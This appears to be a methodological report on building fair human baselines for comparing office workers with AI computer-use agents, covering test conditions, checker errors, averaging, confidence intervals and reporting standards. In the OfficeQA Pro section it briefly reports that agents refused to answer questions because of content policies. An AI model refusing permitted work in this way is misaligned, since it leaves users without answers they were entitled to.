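| Pay for training (144 hours) | – | $3,600 | – |
| Bonuses, at most $3 for each of 192 attempts | $576 | $576 | $576 |
| Finding and screening people | $450 | $450 | $2,400 |
| Writing lessons and practice tasks (60 hours) | – | $3,000 | – |
| Trainer for four classes of six (24 hours) | – | $1,200 | – |
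| Supervising test sessions (15 hours per group) | $750 | $750 | $750 |
| **Total** | **$3,276** | **$11,076** | **$6,726** |

The screening cost for newcomers and trainees covers 72 unsuccessful applicants per group at 15 minutes each. For experienced clerks, it assumes a finder's fee of $100 per person. A pilot with six trainees, two newcomers and two clerks adds $1,950, and 40 hours of checking rejected attempts by hand add $2,000. The whole study costs about $25,000, not counting the test copy of the finance system or the benchmark.

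The trained group is the most expensive, even though its members earn half as much per hour as the clerks. Most of the money goes on writing the course, teaching it and paying people to attend, whereas employers have already paid to train the experienced clerks.

If the firm can afford only one group, it should keep the experienced workers, because the agent would take over their work and their successes show that the tasks are possible. Testing them alone would cost about $7,600, including a small pilot and a third of the checking. The firm would not learn how much training contributes, but it doesn't need this to compare the agent with its staff.

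If even that is too much, 12 experienced clerks are still a better choice than 24 newcomers. Results from the smaller group will be less precise, but the firm can calculate how uncertain they are. The newcomers' results would describe people the firm doesn't employ, however precise they were. Newcomers would be the better choice only if the firm were making a different decision, such as whether to use the agent instead of temporary workers who had just finished a day's training.

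## Giving people and agents the same task, tools and scoring

Even with the right participants, a comparison is misleading if the people and the agent take different tests. In the accounts-payable study, for example, a clerk might get one attempt at each invoice while the agent gets five and the researchers count only the best one.

### Conditions to match or report

Eight conditions often differ between human and agent tests. Researchers should match them where possible and report any remaining differences, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires.

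| Condition | Example of a mismatch | Who benefits | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording | Only the agent's instruction names the menu to open | Agent | People lose time, or fail, before they reach the right screen |
| Reference material | Clerks keep their own notes on suppliers | People | The agent fails mostly on tasks that depend on those notes |
| Internet and AI help | A participant gives the task to a chatbot | People | A finished answer appears after a pause with no typing |
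| Time or step limit | People have 15 minutes and the agent has 50 steps | Whoever has more room | Many failures end exactly at the limit |
| Number of attempts | The agent's best of five runs counts | Agent | Its average run scores much lower |
| Asking questions | Only the clerks may ask a supervisor | People | The agent fails mostly on ambiguous tasks |
| Screen and input | The agent reads the page's code | Usually the agent | People miss small or unlabelled controls that the agent finds |
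| Motivation | People earn the same whatever they do | Agent | People give up early or make more errors late in the session |

These signs are only clues, since an agent may fail on ambiguous tasks simply because they are harder. The surest check is to repeat a few tasks with the condition changed.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, compared agents that use the screen with agents that type commands. Their 440 desktop tasks came from a benchmark whose instructions listed the steps for someone using the screen, so they rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result and gave both kinds of agent the same text. The same approach works for people. For example, the instruction "Enter this invoice and release it for payment if it matches the order" describes the result without naming a menu or button.

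Even when both sides get the same task text, one may get information elsewhere that the other lacks. Many programs fill in a default name for each new object in their graphical interface. The agents that typed commands had to supply these names themselves, and some failed because their names differed from the defaults.

Reference material is easier to match. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its questions with one fixed collection of workplace documents and allows agents to use nothing else. An invoice test could give the clerks and the agent the same folder of orders and supplier notes, and limit both to that folder.

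Outside help is harder to rule out, but people's answers can contain evidence of it. *ChatBench* (2025) tested people on questions alone and then with a chatbot supplied by the researchers. In 66 cases, someone changed a wrong answer to a right one after using the chatbot, and 63 of the new answers matched the chatbot's. This suggests that few people got answers elsewhere.

A limit in minutes can't be converted into a limit in steps, because people and agents work at different speeds. It is simpler to give both generous limits and record when each attempt ends, so that researchers can calculate the pass rate for any shorter time. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, similarly compares agents and experts at stated time budgets, according to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026).

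Average times also depend on which attempts are counted. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that METR averaged only the times of successful attempts, although participants could give up on a task. Suppose three clerks enter an invoice in 8, 10 and 12 minutes, and two others give up after 15. The successful attempts average 10 minutes, but all five average 12, and the two clerks who gave up would have needed more than 15 minutes to finish. If the agent's average includes its failures, comparing it with the 10-minute average makes people look too fast.

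The number of attempts can considerably change how an agent compares with people. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode about RE-Bench, reports that early agents did much better against experts when researchers ran several independent trials and took the best result. This is reasonable when the score is visible, as with the speed of a program. But an accounts office doesn't know which of five versions of an invoice is right, so it can't pick the best one.

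Asking a question is sometimes the correct action. A clerk who sees that an invoice is higher than the order should contact the buyer, and if the test forbids this, careful clerks have to guess. One solution is to let clerks and the agent send questions to a researcher, who replies from a prepared list of answers.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends asking participants about their equipment, or setting minimum requirements for it, because screen size and resolution affect what people see. It also notes that people, unlike algorithms, get tired. Researchers can randomize the task order so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same tasks. But if clerks normally enter invoices for hours at a time, a test that removes all fatigue will overstate how well they do at work.

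Bonuses seem to improve people's accuracy a little. ChatBench ran one pilot without bonuses and another that paid $0.10 for each correct answer on top of a flat $5. Accuracy was higher with bonuses in 19 of 27 comparisons, but the same people contributed to several of them, so they are weaker evidence than 27 separate experiments.

### When identical conditions are unfair

Researchers who compare animal species have a similar problem, because giving a bird and a monkey the same puzzle box doesn't ensure that it tests the same thing in both. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* lists three preconditions for a valid comparison: every animal must be able to perceive the test materials, have the motor skills to handle the apparatus, and be motivated to take part.

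UI-CUBE required participants to type JSON by hand, which is a poor way to test people who never do this at work. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from cognitive science between what someone can do and what they actually do in a particular test. A clerk who finds every figure and leaves out a comma in the JSON is competent at the task but performs badly on the test.

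A fairer test would let people fill in a form and the agent return JSON, then convert both into the same kind of record before the checker runs. The form also gives people some help, because its labels show what the test requires and it may reject a date typed in the amount box. The agent's instructions should therefore list the same fields and rules.

Access to the page's code can give the agent an advantage. In the stock-transfer example, a person sees icons of a tick and a disk, but the code might label the buttons "Check entries" and "Post document". An agent that reads those labels doesn't have to work out what the icons mean, which is one of a newcomer's main difficulties.

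Whether this is unfair depends on what the researchers want to know. They can give both sides the same inputs, such as the same screen image, mouse and keyboard, to find out who does better with a given interface. Or they can let each side work as it normally would, to find out which would do the job better. The clerk would have two monitors, a notebook and a colleague to ask, while the agent would have the page's code and direct access to the invoice files.

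The firm needs to compare clerks and the agent as each would normally work, because it would never make the agent work like a clerk. But if the agent scores higher, the firm can't conclude that the agent is better at finding its way around a screen, since its tools may account for the whole difference.

Zhou and colleagues' results show how much tools can matter. Their best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best agent using commands completed 48.2%, but the available commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. After the researchers added the missing commands, the score rose to 69.3%. They treat this figure as an upper bound because they used the checkers to identify the gaps.

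The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. *OpenComputer* (2026) found that screen agents had higher pass rates on 343 desktop tasks that could be done either on screen or with commands, although the agent that used commands was faster. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every agent that used commands beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks selected to suit commands. A benchmark built around spreadsheet exports could similarly favour an agent over clerks who normally work on screen.

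### The human test in OfficeQA Pro

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) matched several of these conditions. The benchmark, from the software company Databricks, consists of questions about the US Treasury Bulletins, about 89,000 pages of financial reports. Nearly all the answers are numbers. Three annotators and three agents answered 30 questions drawn at random from a larger version of the benchmark that also includes easier questions. People and agents got the same instructions, and the same program scored their answers.

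The annotators took the test under two conditions, in March 2026 or earlier. They first had to find the figures in the full collection, using a website with basic search. Later they got the exact pages they needed. The agents worked either from the same PDF files or from text that Databricks' software had extracted from those files.

| Material | Who | Correct | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
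| Right pages supplied | People, PDF | 51.1% | 19.2 |
| Right pages supplied | Agents, PDF | 71.1% | 5.3 |
| Right pages supplied | Agents, extracted text | 72.2% | 2.1 |
| Full collection | People, PDF | 34.6% | 31.4 |
| Full collection | Agents, PDF | 50.0% | 15.4 |
| Full collection | Agents, extracted text | 56.7% | 3.5 |

The agents' figures are averages for systems built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and newer agents would probably do better.

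The annotators had helped create questions for the benchmark and knew the documents, although none of them answered a question they had written or reviewed. Yet they got only about half the answers right, even with the correct pages in front of them. Their most common error was choosing the wrong figure, for example by using the total for "Public Debt Securities" when the question asked for "Total interest-bearing Public Debt". Someone who works with government debt might have noticed the difference at once.

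Knowing a set of documents is therefore a poor substitute for domain knowledge. The annotators' score doesn't represent how well financial analysts would do, so it can't show that agents outperform them.

The rise from 34.6% to 51.1% may also overstate how much having the right pages helps, because the annotators had already worked on the questions once. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had them search the full collection first because anyone who had already seen the right pages would have known where to look.

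The times aren't entirely comparable either, even when both sides used PDFs. In pilot runs, agents took two to four hours per question and spent most of that time installing software to read the files. The researchers then installed it in advance. A firm would set up an agent this way, so it suits a comparison of normal ways of working, but the 15.4 minutes don't include that preparation.

### Answer formats and strict marking

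Some of the annotators' mistakes had little to do with finance. They gave 19.519 trillion when the question asked for millions, wrote a percentage instead of a decimal, or typed 0.8525 instead of 0.88525. The agents made no typing errors because they calculated with programs, but they had problems that people did not, such as misreading PDFs and refusing to answer because of content policies.

The scores in the table allow no numerical error, so if the right answer is 543 million, 543.1 million is wrong. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also scored the answers with tolerances of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The mistyped answer 0.8525 is 3.7% too low, so it would be accepted at 5% but rejected at 1%. None of these tolerances would accept 19.519 in place of 19,519,306, although a manager would understand "19.519 trillion".

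The chart of individual scores has labels of 10.34%, 13.79% and about 20.7%, which correspond to three, four and six correct answers out of 29. These appear to belong to one annotator working with the full collection, who would have had three answers right under exact marking and six with a 5% tolerance. If so, the other two annotators averaged about 47% under exact marking, close to the agents' 50.0% from the same PDFs, and one person's results may explain most of the gap in accuracy.

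A generous tolerance can also reward guesses. Without documents or internet access, the models got under 3% of the main benchmark's 133 questions exactly right, but 17–24% within 5%. On one question about a debt ratio, they used figures from another government source and the wrong definition of debt, yet came within about 0.5% of the answer, so a checker with a 1% tolerance would mark them correct.

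The tolerance for error should therefore depend on the job. A payment has to be right to the cent, but a rough budget forecast does not. Researchers can prevent many of the unit errors by printing "million dollars" beside the answer box and giving the agent the same information.

Some benchmarks give credit for parts of an answer. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) marks each factual claim in an answer separately, using the same criteria for people and AI models. People scored 78.6% on questions about Word files, 68.3% on PowerPoint files and 45.9% on Excel files. Using the same criteria doesn't make up for a lack of expertise, though. The participants had general office skills, and the benchmark's developers consider the Excel figure less informative than the other two.

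### How often failure verdicts are wrong

An attempt can also fail because the checker is wrong. In their July 2026 audit of 150 failed agent runs, Dong and colleagues judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, but the rate and the causes varied between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Acceptable result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
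| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and even WorkArena's result is compatible with a true rate above 10%.

Some broken tasks are impossible for people as well as agents. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Other tasks might be broken only for agents. In AssistantBench, agents ran into CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to block automated programs, but a person could usually solve them and continue.

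The estimated share of wrong verdicts also depended on who reviewed the runs. Two AI models examined all 150 runs. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed. On those 104 runs, the estimates from the two models and the two groups ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The final labels came from majority votes on the runs that people reviewed, and from the models' agreed labels on the rest.

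### Auditing human failures the same way

Researchers can adapt this procedure for a human baseline:

1. **Keep the evidence.** Save a screen recording, the final state of the application and the checker's message for every attempt. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the two AI reviewers found only 8 and 6 wrongly rejected results, instead of 14 and 10.
2. **Check the reference answers.** While building OfficeQA Pro, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues reviewed questions on which AI agents gave conflicting answers, and corrected the official answer when another one proved right. Reviewers can do the same when people's answers conflict with the official one.
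3. **Label each failure.** Two people who know the work independently decide whether it was a genuine failure, an acceptable result, a broken task or unclear. A third person settles disagreements.
4. **Review some passes.** Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit can't show how often checkers accept bad work.
5. **Correct both sides.** Repair the checker and run it again on every saved result from people and agents.

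Some tasks have no single correct answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to judge items from nine benchmarks, most of them about social or moral questions. The participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. Experienced clerks may also disagree about whether to refer an invoice to a manager, so researchers should decide which answers are acceptable before the test.

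A simple calculation shows how much an audit could matter. Suppose people fail 38.8% of the tasks, as newcomers did on UI-CUBE's complex tasks, and 15.3% of those verdicts are wrong:

0.153 × 38.8 = 5.9

Counting broken tasks as passes would raise the pass rate by 5.9 points, from 61.2% to 67.1%. Based on the audit's confidence interval, the increase could be 4.0 to 8.5 points. Removing the broken tasks from the test instead would give a pass rate of about 66.6%.

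The agents' results need the same correction. UI-CUBE's best agent passed 28.4% of the complex tasks at full HD. If 15.3% of its failure verdicts were also wrong, its score would rise to 39.4%. Correcting only the people's results would widen their lead from 32.8 points to 38.7, but correcting both sets of results would narrow it to 27.8.

Researchers shouldn't directly apply the 15.3% to a human baseline, because the share of recorded failures that are wrong depends on how good the worker is. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct results and makes no other mistakes. An agent that does 30% of the tasks correctly will have a recorded failure rate of 71.5%, and about 2% of those failures will be correct work. A clerk who does 98% correctly will have a recorded failure rate of 6.9%, and about 71% of those failures will be correct work.

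## Calculating and reporting the human figure

After reviewers correct the checker's errors, each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Researchers then combine these results into one figure, which can change by more than ten points depending on how they average the results.

### Four averages of the same attempts

Suppose three clerks each get three expense tasks and one stock task in random order. Ana finishes all four, but Ben has time for only three and Carla for only two.

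| Task | Ana | Ben | Carla | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 100% |
| Expense 2 | Pass | Fail | – | 50% |
| Expense 3 | Pass | – | – | 100% |
| Stock 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 33.3% |
| Pass rate | 100% | 33.3% | 50% | |

These nine attempts have four different averages:

| Average over | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6 / 9 | 66.7% |
| Tasks | (100 + 50 + 100 + 33.3) / 4 | 70.8% |
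| People | (100 + 33.3 + 50) / 3 | 61.1% |
| Task groups | (83.3 + 33.3) / 2 | 58.3% |

The average over attempts gives Ana the most weight because she made four of the nine attempts. The average over people weights the clerks equally, but they did different tasks, so Ben's 33.3% and Carla's 50% aren't really comparable. The average over tasks is usually the closest match for an agent's score, since agents normally attempt every task equally often. But here the 100% for the third expense task comes from Ana alone, and Ben and Carla might well have failed it.

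Because no formula can supply missing attempts, it is better to plan the study with the same number of tasks for every clerk and the same number of attempts at every task. The averages over attempts, tasks and people are then identical.

The average over task groups would still differ, because it gives the single stock task as much weight as the three expense tasks together. UI-CUBE's human score seems to be an average of this kind. The choice of average can change which agent ranks first, as it does in *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026). *OS-Omni* has 48 tasks on each of six platforms, such as Windows and Android, and 12 workflows that combine a desktop computer with a phone. GPT-6 Astra solved 201 of the 300 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 200. But Claude solved three more of the 12 combined workflows, so it leads by 68.5% to 66.1% when those 12 count as much as each group of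 48. The human score is 77.3% when averaged over groups and 76.5% when averaged over tasks.

A firm can instead use weights that match its own work. If 90% of its workload is expense claims and 10% is stock entries, the clerks' score is 0.9 × 83.3 + 0.1 × 33.3 = 78.3%.

### A typical person, the best person and a majority

A "human score" can also mean the share of tasks that at least one person in a group passes, which is usually much higher than one person's score. If five clerks attempt every task, and each has an independent 70% chance of passing it, at least one of them will pass about 99.8% of the tasks on average.

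| What the figure counts | Clerks | Comparable agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate of one person | 70% | Average of single runs |
| Tasks that at least three of the five people pass | 84% | Tasks that at least three of five runs pass |
| Tasks that at least one of the five people passes | 99.8% | Tasks that at least one of five runs passes |

An office that has one clerk enter each invoice should use the first row. The 99.8% figure shows only that the tasks are possible. Comparing it with an agent's single run would make the agent look far worse than an equally able clerk.

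The best person is the one with the highest overall score, who may simply have been lucky. If these five equally good clerks each did 20 tasks, the top score would average a little over 80%. The fair comparison is with the agent's best score from five complete runs.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) show in *H-ARC* how much these quantities can differ. They tested people on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. On the 400 harder puzzles, people averaged 47.8% on their first try and 64.2% within three tries, with feedback after each try. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one participant found the solution, but this is not any individual's score, because each participant got only five puzzles. The 64.2% can be compared with the score of an agent that also gets three tries and learns after each one whether it was right.

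The share of tasks that at least one person solves also grows with the number of people. If each person has a 40% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of three people will solve it 78% of the time, and at least one of ten 99% of the time. The share therefore means little without the number of people per task. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), a benchmark of similar puzzles, assigned each task to at least six people. Only one of six solved the task that the researchers consider the most abstract. If only three people had tried it, it could easily have gone unsolved and looked impossible.

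Majority scores are common in tests of language understanding. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes how researchers obtained the human scores for the benchmark SuperGLUE. In one SuperGLUE test, five people labelled each of 500 examples, and the majority label was correct 93.6% of the time. This is a group's score, so the fair comparison is a majority vote among several runs of the AI system. Voting can also lower the score. If each person had only a 40% chance of passing a task, a majority of five would pass it 32% of the time.

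### How uncertain the pass rate is

In UI-CUBE, newcomers passed 62.5% of the eight Workday tasks. If each task had one attempt, that is five passes out of eight, and another eight attempts by similar people could easily have produced three or seven. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

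(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed pass rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If newcomers pass five of eight attempts, the interval for their true pass rate on such tasks runs from about 31% to 86%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a simpler formula for AI benchmarks, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is meant for large numbers of questions and is unreliable in small human studies. For the Kanban board, where people passed all eight tasks, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 68% to 100%.

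Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent. In practice, someone who misunderstands the software on one task is likely to do so on the next, and BreakingWeb's four annotators ranged from 60% to 89% on comparable sets of tasks. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of attempts per person, and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. *ρ* is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person passes everything or nothing. WorkArena++ had 98 attempts. With seven attempts per person and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6, so the 98 attempts give about as much information as 61 independent ones. The interval around the volunteers' 93.9% widens from 87–97% to 85–98%.

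Adding people therefore helps more than giving each person more tasks. With the same correlation, 98 attempts by seven people provide about as much information as 43 independent attempts, while one attempt by each of 98 people provides 98 independent attempts.

The correlation between one person's results on different tasks can be considerable. In the ARC study, 33.8% of participants solved every puzzle they tried from the harder set, and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had had the same 64.2% chance of solving each of five puzzles, about 11% would have solved them all and fewer than 1% would have solved none. People who left after one or two puzzles account for some of the excess, but probably not all of it.

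Related tasks cause the same problem. When a reading test asks several questions about each passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, about three times as large on one reading test but only 10% larger on another. A benchmark with twenty variants of one invoice form probably provides much less information than one with twenty different forms.

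A confidence interval also doesn't account for people who drop out. In the ARC study, 242 of the 946 people who worked on the harder puzzles did not finish. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average of 64.2% would have been 55.9% if those people had failed every remaining puzzle, and 68.9% if they had solved every one. They consider both extremes somewhat unrealistic, since people may leave because they are bored or short of time. Any study with missing attempts can calculate the same range to show how much dropouts could affect its average.

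### Comparing people and an agent on the same tasks

A paired comparison subtracts the agent's score from the people's score on each task and averages the differences. This is a better way to judge the gap than separate intervals for people and the agent, because the same tasks are usually hard for both. In this invented example, four clerks and four agent runs attempt each of eight tasks.

| Task | Clerks who passed | Agent runs that passed | Difference (points) |
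|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50 |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 25 |
| 7 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50 |
| 8 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| All | 75% | 50% | 25 |

The eight differences have a standard deviation of 23.1 points. Dividing this by √8 gives a standard error of 8.2 points. With so few tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 instead of 1.96, so the interval for the clerks' lead runs from 6 to 44 points. Treating the two columns as unrelated gives a standard error of 14.9 points and an interval from −7 to 57, which includes zero and so doesn't establish that the clerks are better.

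This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of clerks. If the same four clerks did every task, another four might have scored quite differently. Researchers can account for both by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and clerks from the results, with replacement, and recalculating the difference each time.

Extra agent runs cost little, but their benefit is limited. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from very easy to very hard, running each task four times instead of once halves the variance (the square of the standard error). No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

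Pairing requires results for the same tasks, so if people attempted 140 tasks and the agent attempted 519, the comparison should use the agent's score on those 140. The version of the test has to match as well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to choose one correct answer but 44% when it had to identify all the correct ones, though the two sets of questions also differed slightly. The human scores came from the harder version, so comparing them with the 59% would make o3 look better than it was.

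### Time and steps

In the earlier invoice example, three clerks succeeded after 8, 10 and 12 minutes, and two gave up after 15. A median can include all five, because it depends only on the order of the times. Counting the two unfinished attempts as longer than 15 minutes gives a median of 12. Researchers can also report the share of clerks who had succeeded by a given time, which is 40% after 10 minutes and 60% after 12. This share can be calculated even when most people fail and the median completion time is unknown.

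Including failed attempts can distort the agent's average time too. *OSExpert* (2026) reports that agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on its tasks. In one group of tasks, OpenAI's computer-use-preview averaged 252 seconds and the experts averaged 18. But that agent succeeded on at most 4% of the tasks in any group, so its times mostly measure how long it ran before failing rather than how long it would need to do the work.

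A report can combine success and effort by counting only the passes that took no more steps than a person took. In *ComponentBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of tasks with one set of tools, but only 56.1% within the human number of steps. The lower figure still favours the agent, because one agent step could contain up to four actions.

The result of a comparison depends on which person provides the human figure. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives an efficient sequence of actions for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Two computer science graduate students took the steps from sources such as forum answers, or worked them out themselves, and used keyboard shortcuts where they helped. They checked each other's sequences, then carried them out to confirm that they passed. The best agents of the 16 examined used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

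These sequences are carefully prepared routes, so they don't show how many steps people usually take. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps for an expense claim:

| Reference | Steps | Agent's steps as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient route | 10 | 2.0 |
| Average experienced clerk | 12 | 1.7 |
| Average newcomer | 25 | 0.8 |

The same run takes twice as many steps as the shortest route but 20% fewer than a newcomer. UI-CUBE found that Claude needed 2.1 times as many steps as people who were new to the applications, so it probably took more than 2.1 times as many steps as the shortest route.

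The step count also depends on how a step is defined. Abhyankar and colleagues made a second version of each sequence that groups actions a person could perform from the same view of the screen, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter. Grouping reduced the average for spreadsheet tasks from 13.6 steps to 5.9.

The researchers' scoring also gives less weight to long detours than a plain average of step ratios would. Each success counts as the efficient number of steps divided by the number the agent took. Agent S2, using Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks and had a weighted score of 28.2%, and 41.4 / 28.2 is about 1.5. If an agent takes the shortest route on one task and four times as many steps as necessary on another, its average efficiency is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 62.5%, which corresponds to 1.6 times the necessary steps, but the plain average of the two step ratios is 2.5.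 A report should state how it calculated the ratio.

### What to report

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* has three items on human baselines, which cover the participants, their results and the test conditions. Each item has a minimum and a fuller version. For the results, the minimum is a suitable summary figure, while full credit also requires a measure of uncertainty and a reason for choosing that figure. The table adapts these items to enterprise software, using invented results for the experienced clerks in the accounts-payable study, and adds rows on familiarity and the checker.

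| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Participants and recruitment | 24 accounts-payable clerks, six from the firm and 18 from four others. All volunteered, so they may be more confident than average. |
| Familiarity | At least a year in this application and 40 hours in the last four weeks. No training before the test. |
| Differences from the agent's test | Each clerk did 8 of the 24 tasks. The agent did all 24, from the same instructions. |
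| Score and uncertainty | 177 of 192 attempts passed (92%). Every task had eight attempts. The 95% interval is 84–96%, assuming a correlation of 0.2 within each clerk's results. |
| Time and resources | 15 minutes per task, one page of company rules, no AI tools. The median time was 6 minutes. |
| Motivation | $50 an hour and $3 for each correct result. |
| Problems | The system crashed in one session, and that clerk got the lost time back. |
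| Checker | Two reviewers examined 21 recorded failures and accepted six of them as correct work. |

Researchers should also publish the result of every attempt, with one code for the person and another for the task. Readers can then calculate a different average or make a paired comparison.

Even detailed reports often omit some of this. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three AI model reports from spring 2025. For the virology test, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included confidence intervals but no human scores. OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 4 included human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

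Under the standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Developers who use a baseline that someone else measured still have to include its details in their own report.

### How figures change when authors copy them

The human score for WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, shows why these details should be reported with the number. *WorkArena++* gives the score as 78.2%. Shen and colleagues give 88% and cite *WebArena* (2023), which reports 78.24%. *WebArena* also reports that five computer science graduate students attempted 170 tasks. If each task was attempted once, they passed 133.

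The 88% comes from Xie and colleagues, who sampled 100 WebArena tasks and tested people on them in the same way as on their own benchmark, OSWorld. Both figures were measured, but with different people and different samples of tasks.

They may not conflict. If the five graduate students shared the 170 tasks equally, each did 34. If results from the same student have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 4.3, so the 170 attempts give about as much information as 40 independent ones. The 95% interval around 78.24% then runs from about 63% to 88%.

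Later papers can also misinterpret a human figure they copy. *WebATLAS* (2025) cites the 78% human success rate on WebArena as evidence that many of its tasks "cannot be performed". The original study doesn't support this, because half of the failures happened when people misread the request, gave an incomplete answer or left the work unfinished. For example, one student might give the travel distance when the task asked for the travel time, but another person could have passed the same task. Some WebArena tasks may well be broken, but an average pass rate can't show how many.

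Two other comparisons in *OS-Omni* have similar problems. Shen and colleagues report that their tasks take people an average of 67.54 steps, compared with 15.0 for OSWorld. The 15 appears to be the limit that Xie and colleagues set for agents, not the number of steps people took. Shen and colleagues also divide their mean time of 200.97 seconds by OSWorld's median of 111.94 seconds to conclude that their tasks take 1.8 times as long. Many OSWorld tasks took people 900 seconds or more, which raises OSWorld's mean well above its median, so comparing the two means would probably give a smaller ratio.

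Anyone who cites a human score should also copy the test conditions from the original paper. For WebArena, one line is enough: "78.24%, five computer science graduate students, 170 tasks, average pass rate".

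## What the agent already knows about the application

A comparison between people and an agent should state how familiar each was with the application. An agent can become familiar with it in three ways. The model may have been trained on the application's manuals, screenshots or recorded sessions. The testers may supply instructions or demonstrations. The harness may save notes from earlier tasks and give them to the model in later ones.

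| Source of familiarity | How to check it | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ask the developer, and ask the model about the application's menus without showing it the screen | Use a version released after training ended, or alter the interface |
| Instructions and demonstrations | Read the full prompt and every document the agent can search | Give a fixed set and publish it |
| Memory | Inspect the stored notes before and after each task | Delete them, or restore the same saved copy before every task |

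Training is the hardest of these to check. If a model can name the menu entry for moving goods, its training probably included the program or a similar one. Failing to name the entry doesn't rule this out, because the model may still recognise the screen when it appears.

### Practice that happened in training

Developers can train agents on trajectories, which are recordings of the screens people saw and the actions they took. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) attributes the success of UI-TARS and OpenCUA, then the most successful models with published technical details, mainly to large amounts of such data. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenCUA's developers employed 634 annotators, who collected about 22,000 tasks in six months. An agent trained this way has had far more practice with computers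 than the students in the OSWorld baseline had with the benchmark's programs.

Human recordings don't explain every high score, though. XLANG Lab also reports that its top-ranked systems, led by CoAct-1 with 60.76%, used reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which had no specific training in computer use. Since then, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), developers have often trained specialised models in automatically generated environments where a program can check the result. By August 2026 the top score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) was 90.2%. Yoon and colleagues warn that OSWorld is so widely used that tasks in its applications may already be in the training data, so it is hard to tell how much of that score comes from familiarity.

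Agents seem to have more trouble with applications they have rarely seen. Cristescu and colleagues found that the agents in UI-CUBE often misread unlabelled icons in less popular applications. But UI-CUBE doesn't count these errors by application, so it can't show how many failures they caused.

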